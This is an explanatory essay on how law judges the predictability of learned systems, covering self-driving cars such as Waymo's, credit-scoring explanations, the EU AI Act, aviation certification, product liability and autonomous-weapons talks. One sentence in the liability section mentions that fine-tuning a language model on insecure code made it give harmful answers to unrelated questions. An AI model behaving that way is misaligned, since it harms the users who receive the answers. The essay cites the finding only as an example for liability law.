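Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself "safely" and "legally". The Act defines travelling legally as doing so "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so the government can authorise a car that might occasionally break the law.

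The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A fleet could therefore have fewer crashes than the general public and still fail to meet it.

The two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same car. Suppose a car correctly stops for 99,999 of 100,000 school buses. A British official deciding whether to authorise it could consider that failure rate acceptable, but a police officer in Austin who saw the one failure would treat it as a violation, regardless of the other 99,999 stops. British law accepts from the beginning that authorised vehicles will commit some infractions, though the company responsible for a vehicle can still be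 penalised for them.

A standard based on risk still requires prediction. Officials must decide how much risk is acceptable, and a developer must then show that its cars meet that level in conditions that may be too rare to measure. If the acceptable rate were one violation per 100,000 encounters with school buses, the developer would need 300,000 correct stops in a row to support the claim, by the rule of three. It would need to start the count again after a major software change, such as the one in August 2025.

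### The case for keeping a safer fleet on the road

Waymo defends its cars by citing their average record. When it announced the school bus recall, it said its cars had one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

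An invented example shows why this argument is strong. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has one. The fleet drives 20 million miles a month, so it has 20 of these crashes a month. Engineers then discover a defect that causes one additional crash per 100 million miles, or 0.2 a month. If a regulator stops the whole fleet for a month and its passengers travel the same distance with human drivers, they will have 80 crashes, about 60 more than if the fleet had kept driving with the defect.

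The public can also react to a company's total crashes when its crash rate is the better measure of safety. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the company had more of its cars on the road. If those cars replaced trips by more dangerous drivers, total crashes in the city may have fallen.

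The invented example assumes that the regulator has to stop the whole fleet, which California did not do. It also assumes that the safety record applies where the defect occurs. Waymo has carried passengers on freeways only since November 2025, with two interruptions, so its record comes mainly from slower streets.

An average also does not show who bears the remaining risk. A worker repairing a closed freeway lane gains little from fewer crashes at city junctions, but may die if one car drives between the cones. Traffic law protects these workers by making the closure apply to every vehicle. If a company could offset an illegal entry against good driving elsewhere, the workers would lose that protection without their consent.

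### What a failed repair shows

Critics give more weight to repeated failures than to first ones. Any developer can miss a problem the first time, but a company that returns a repaired system to service is predicting that the repair will work, and others can check that prediction. Waymo said its school bus fixes were sufficient, and incidents continued. It updated the software for closed freeway lanes in June, and its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. It changed the operating limits on 6 November, and three more cars entered closed lanes within three days. Koopman argues that failed quick fixes cast doubt on Waymo's process for validating them. He also asks whether a greater reliance on end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system handles everything from the sensors to the steering, has made repairs harder to get right.

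The evidence supports the criticism of validation better than it supports blaming end-to-end learning. The filings do not identify it as the cause, and the school bus failure came from an interaction between a deliberately designed feature and a new prediction method. One recurrence also does not prove that a repair was useless. If new software reduces the chance of entering a closed lane by 90%, a large enough fleet will still enter some closed lanes.

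Such a repair is also hard to test. Suppose the old software makes a car enter one closure in 500. Engineers try the new software at 300 closures, and no car enters. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the old software would have had a 55% chance of producing the same result. To show with 95% confidence that the new software enters fewer than one closure in 5,000, the engineers would need about 15,000 successes in a row. They can simulate that many, but the simulations will omit anything about real closures that the engineers failed to foresee.

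Before returning to freeways, Waymo could publish how many closures it expects its cars to enter for every 10,000 they encounter. It could later publish the actual number, which would give the public the information it needs to judge the repair. If the cars entered two, the breaches would be unlawful whatever the company had predicted. They would be evidence that it cannot predict its system if it had predicted none, but not if it had predicted three.

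Waymo's cars may be much safer than human drivers on the streets where they have driven most, and yet the company may be unable to predict what they will do at a closed lane. Together, these claims support restricting the service only in conditions where the company's predictions have failed. Such a restriction works only if the cars can avoid those conditions. Companies can usually obtain roadwork schedules in advance, but police may hold back traffic on any freeway at a few minutes' notice, so Waymo's cars can be sure of avoiding that situation only by staying off freeways altogether.

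## Laws that demand reasons, proof or foreseeable effects

Traffic law covers what a car has done. Other laws also require the people who build or use a tuned system to explain a past decision, for example, or to forecast whom a weapon might hit. Explaining a past decision is usually possible because the developer can run the system again on the same input, but forecasting is harder because nobody has the input yet.

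### Why a bank refused a loan

Regulation B, a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires American lenders who refuse someone credit to tell the applicant why. The paragraph quoted in *Reg B adverse action* requires the lender to state the principal reasons specifically. A lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low.

A lender with an automated scoring model therefore has to decide which of the model's inputs were the principal ones. The official interpretation of the rule, CFPB's *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014), does not prescribe one method. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those whose total score was at or just above the pass mark.

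Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires 60 to pass. An applicant with 40 points receives a refusal.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Gap | Average of those who just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 20 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Use of card limits | 18 | 27 | 9 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 72 | 32 | 61 | 21 |

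Her main problem is her income when she is compared with all applicants, but her short credit history when she is compared with those who just passed. For a model that adds up points, the attribution method SHAP calculates these same gaps when the comparison group is its baseline. Both answers are correct and the rule permits both, so the lender's choice of baseline determines which reason comes first.

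With three factors, the lender could list all of them. But a model may use 200, and according to the official interpretation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The choice of baseline then determines which factors the applicant learns about.

A neural network's inputs can interact, which creates a further difficulty. Suppose a network deducts 20 points only if an applicant has both a low income and a short history. Measured against a baseline with neither problem, SHAP attributes 10 points to each. This understates the benefit of correcting just one, which would restore all 20 points. The deduction also has no single principal reason.

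The lender can still comply. The official interpretation requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the model scored, but not to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or what would have changed the result. A truthful notice can therefore be little help to someone who wants to apply again.

### What would have changed the answer

European law comes closer to that question. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes how a phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer went to court to get it.

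In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person whose credit is assessed automatically must receive an explanation that enables them to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" (ruling quoted in datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). If it believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

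The CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) rejects a complex formula as an explanation, so publishing a network's weights would not be enough. It suggests that a company might meet its duty to explain by telling the person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

A company can work this out for a tuned system without any attribution method, by changing the input data and running the model again. In the loan example, suppose income and history are each worth at most 28 points and card use is worth up to 40. Raising the applicant's income enough to earn all 28 points would bring her total to 58, and a longer history would bring it to 56. Paying off her cards would bring it to 62, which is enough to get the loan. Card use came second under both American comparisons, but it is the only factor that could have reversed the refusal on its own.

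Such an answer is valid only for the version of the model that made the decision. A company that retrains its model every month has to keep the old versions, since a new one might refuse the same applicant for another reason or accept her. The company also has to try several values, because a neural network that accepts an applicant with an income of €2,200 might reject her at €2,400. Lenders can prevent this by restricting training so that a higher income never lowers the score.

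The right applies to more companies than its wording suggests. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the Court had held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A scoring agency therefore can't avoid the duty just because the phone company made the final choice.

A lender can satisfy either the American rule or the European one by examining an individual decision after it is made, without knowing how the model will treat an unusual future applicant.

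### Robustness as a condition of sale

The EU's AI Act imposes more requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness and systems for purposes such as hiring. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this resilience. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and how the developer measured it.

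An accuracy figure is easy to state, but it may mean little in new conditions. A program that detected skin cancer by the ink around moles could truthfully declare 90% accuracy. Consistent performance is much harder to show. A lender that tuned its model in years of steady growth doesn't know how accurate it will be in a recession, and will find out only when borrowers fail to repay, perhaps a year after the model approved them.

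A requirement to be "as resilient as possible" measures a system against what was achievable, much as regret does, so a system that sometimes fails can still meet it. If a search finds conditions in which a simple alternative works and the tuned system does not, the developer will struggle to argue that its system meets the requirement without at least adding the alternative as a fallback. A developer who has never searched could make the argument more easily, but only because nobody has looked for a counterexample. Regulators who want developers to search would therefore have to ask them what they have tried.

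Other articles limit the duty to what developers can foresee. Developers must analyze known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including foreseeable misuse, and use data that represents the intended setting well enough. After the sale, they must keep collecting evidence of how the system performs. A developer can meet these duties even if the system later does something nobody expected.

These duties were to apply from August 2026 to systems in listed fields such as credit, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the new date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. A developer who follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply, whereas one without a standard has to argue that its own interpretation of "appropriate" is correct. The European standards bodies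 CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. Their first draft to reach public consultation, in late 2025, covered quality management.

A robustness standard could specify which stress tests developers should run and how to report them, so that buyers could compare systems, though no list of tests would cover every condition.

### Tracing aircraft software to its requirements

The AI Act leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law, which has required proof before use for decades. Under the current software guidance, DO-178C, developers must trace each written requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace in the other direction, so that code without a requirement stands out as a possible source of unintended behaviour. Like DO-178B, which it replaced in 2011, DO-178C does not set a numerical failure rate.

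They also measure how much of the program the tests exercise. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three cases are enough here: both conditions true, only the wheels on the ground, and only the lever pulled.

A neural network can pass such a check without anyone learning much about the network. The program that runs it consists mainly of loops that multiply and add numbers, so a single picture of a runway may execute every line. The network's response to other pictures depends on its weights. A developer can trace the requirement "find the runway" to the network as a whole, but not to any individual weight.

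Optimised systems can be certified. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X chooses its advice to pilots from numerical tables that a computer calculated by optimisation, and its developers adjusted the settings after simulating large numbers of encounters between aircraft. In 2018, the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published a standard for it. The task suits this approach unusually well because a few numbers, such as relative height and speed, describe most of the situation, whereas a camera picture contains millions.

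For learned components, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance", which moves much of the tracing from code to data. A developer first declares the operational design domain, for example approaches to paved runways by day with at least five kilometres of visibility. The developer then writes requirements for the data, shows that the collected images cover the domain, and checks the trained model separately from the version installed in the aircraft. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist or work with a person. In November 2025, it published its first formal proposal for rules on AI trustworthiness. A joint group from EUROCAE and SAE International has been drafting an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The group's work concentrates on models that stop learning before they enter service, so that the network used in flight is the same one that was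 tested.

EASA's guidance also asks for a numerical bound on how much worse a model could do in use than in testing. One common bound, known as Hoeffding's inequality, applies to n independent test pictures that nobody used for tuning. With 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln 20 ÷ 2n)

For 10,000 pictures, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes 1.5 million pictures. Both values are far too large for a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so the rest of the aircraft has to compensate for the network's errors. Like the rule of three, the bound holds only if the test pictures represent the pictures the network receives in use.

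### Paying for damage that nobody foresaw

If proof before sale is incomplete, the law can still decide who pays for damage afterwards. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not careless. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so the refused borrower could not claim under it.

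A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product can reasonably be foreseen to be used and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. A developer therefore can't escape liability by showing that an accident happened outside the tuned range. If people can be expected to use a delivery robot in snow, the lack of snow in its training pictures may help an injured person's case.

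Suppose a robot lawnmower with a camera injures a child in a dinosaur costume. The parents normally have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. They cannot find the defect in the software's millions of weights, but three provisions may help. First, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if it refuses. Second, the court will presume a defect if the mower broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such an injury, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Third, if technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the parents need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

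For the last of these, an expert might run the mower's detector on pictures of children with and without costumes. If it missed 40% of the children in costumes but only 1% of the others, the parents would have good evidence of a likely defect without anyone having to explain how the network works. The same test would have been possible before the sale, which matters for the manufacturer's defence.

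The directive exempts a manufacturer from liability if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that it was unaware of the problem. Knowledge that becomes accessible after the sale also counts while the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance through updates. The exemption may therefore no longer apply if a defect that was undiscoverable in 2027 becomes well known after the first accident.

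Unforeseen behaviour with unfamiliar inputs rarely seems to fit this defence. Perhaps nobody at the company thought of dinosaur costumes, but once someone names that condition, checking it takes an afternoon, so the defect was discoverable even though the list of conditions to check is endless. An English court read the defence strictly in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), under the previous directive. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C but could not detect it in an individual bag. The court refused the defence because the risk was known. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer who knows that neural networks fail on unfamiliar inputs could not use the defence on the ground that it was unable to identify which inputs would cause failures.

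Manufacturers can reasonably reply that the infected bags of blood were exceptions to a safe product, whereas every mower of one model runs the same network, so a weakness in the network is part of the design. If general knowledge that networks sometimes fail were enough to defeat the defence, the defence would never protect any learned product, yet the EU chose to keep it. A court might therefore ask whether this type of failure was known.

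The defence is more plausible for behaviour that belongs to no known type. Before 2025, a developer who fine-tuned a language model on insecure code had little reason to expect harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers have since published that result, so a developer who does the same now could hardly call it undiscoverable. Courts have not yet settled which defects count as undiscoverable under the new directive, and countries may exclude the defence altogether, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old one.

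### Weapons and foreseeable effects

When the product is a weapon, compensating people for harm is a poor substitute for predicting it. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, but the law of armed conflict (international humanitarian law) does. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. An attacker therefore has to know something about a weapon's effects before using it.

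This is difficult with an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets by itself after someone activates it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

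Such weapons need not use AI, and some are old. Landmines fit the definition, as do some systems that defend warships against missiles. Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* reports that Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, considers the risk from the ship systems relatively limited because they operate at sea, under human supervision, against missiles with identifiable signatures. He is more worried about munitions that circle in search of an enemy radar and then dive onto it, because the radar may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use. The strike could then be unlawful even if the munition identified the radar correctly.

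The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. They must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, such as a bus that carried soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. The ICRC considers such an assessment possible only if strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of outcomes small.

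An invented example shows why limits can work even for an opaque network. Suppose a swarm of 30 munitions searches an area with 2,000 civilian vehicles. In tests, the network mistook one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a tank, so it should make 0.2 mistakes on average. But if local lorries look unlike those in the tests and the real rate is one in 100, it will misidentify about 20. If the commander confines the swarm to an area with ten civilian vehicles, it cannot misidentify more than ten, however bad the network is. This limit depends on knowing what is in the area and on the munitions staying inside it, but not on the tests.

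The ICRC wants a treaty to require such limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use. It also wants a complete ban on weapons designed or used to target people directly, and on unpredictable weapons. It defines these as weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It is especially concerned about machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation. In its view, a weapon may already be unlawful if the user cannot understand or predict its output, because it may be indiscriminate by nature.

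However, predicting what a weapon will do is different from explaining how it works. Engineers might establish through thousands of trials that a weapon's neural network reliably distinguishes warships from everything else on the open sea, without being able to explain how. That reliability matters more than an explanation to the crew of a fishing boat that the weapon might otherwise attack. An explanation helps if it shows which other conditions would make the weapon fail, but the popular attribution methods cannot be trusted to do that.

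### How much unpredictability does the law already accept?

No weapon is fully predictable. Artillery shells scatter around their target, and soldiers make mistakes when they are frightened or tired. If the law tolerates those errors, a state could argue that it should tolerate a tuned weapon that makes fewer. Russia's delegate made a related claim at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. He said autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm and that he saw no convincing case for additional prohibitions or restrictions, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

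The comparison with artillery holds only where the error rate is known. Gunners can measure how widely a shell scatters, and much the same physics will apply in the next war, but a network's error rate can rise a hundredfold when the vehicles or the weather change. A network's errors also occur together. One frightened soldier may fire at a bus, but if a network mistakes that type of bus for a military lorry, every munition that carries the network may attack such buses on the same day. A low average error rate in past conflicts would not rule out such failures, just as Waymo's low crash rate did not show how its cars would behave at closed lanes.

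Article 36 of the same protocol requires its parties to look for such problems before they use a new weapon, by determining whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC's commentary, this covers the weapon's normal or expected use, and a state need not foresee every possible misuse. A reviewer can therefore approve a tuned weapon for a stated set of conditions, much like an operational design domain, and forbid its use outside those conditions.

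The United States is not a party to the protocol but has its own rules. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires testing to show that autonomous weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. This is hard for a tuned system to meet, because the enemy has an incentive to search for conditions in which the system fails. If one side discovers a paint pattern that causes errors in the network, it will use the pattern everywhere, so a rare condition can become the usual one within days.

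Updating the network in response may also make it fail where the old version worked, so the earlier review no longer describes it. At the September meeting, France noted that the experts' agreed text did not cover legal reviews of modified systems, and the United States listed this among the questions that needed more time.

### The 2026 talks

The text came from three years of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. Participants disagreed about predictability throughout the final year. Under a December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), states would be asked to ensure that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that some participants at a discussion the following month complained that previously agreed language on predictability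 was missing.

The language returned in the July 2026 draft. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), one paragraph prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires, and another required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The draft also called for testing in realistic and variable environments.

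*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that the version states adopted in early September no longer contained those four terms, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The chair of the talks told the September meeting that the measures to reduce risk still rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. But a requirement to "understand" gives a tester less to measure than "predictable and reliable" would have.

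The text is not binding. Before the group adopted it by consensus, Türkiye said that the text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards, as another automatic United Nations transcript shows. It added that each state should review weapons according to its own obligations. On that reading, Article 36 would not bind a state that has not joined Protocol I.

The parties met again in November to decide what to do with the text. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument over the next two years, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts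 may recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Existing law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, including those that run on neural networks. Some states consider this law sufficient. The ICRC agrees that it prohibits such weapons, but argues in its submission to the UN Secretary-General that existing rules don't answer every question. Much of the disagreement is about evidence. The law prohibits a weapon whose effects its user cannot limit, but it doesn't specify how many trials, and under what conditions, would show that the user can limit them. Each state decides that for itself and rarely publishes the results, so civilians in the area of an attack cannot check the prediction their safety depends on.
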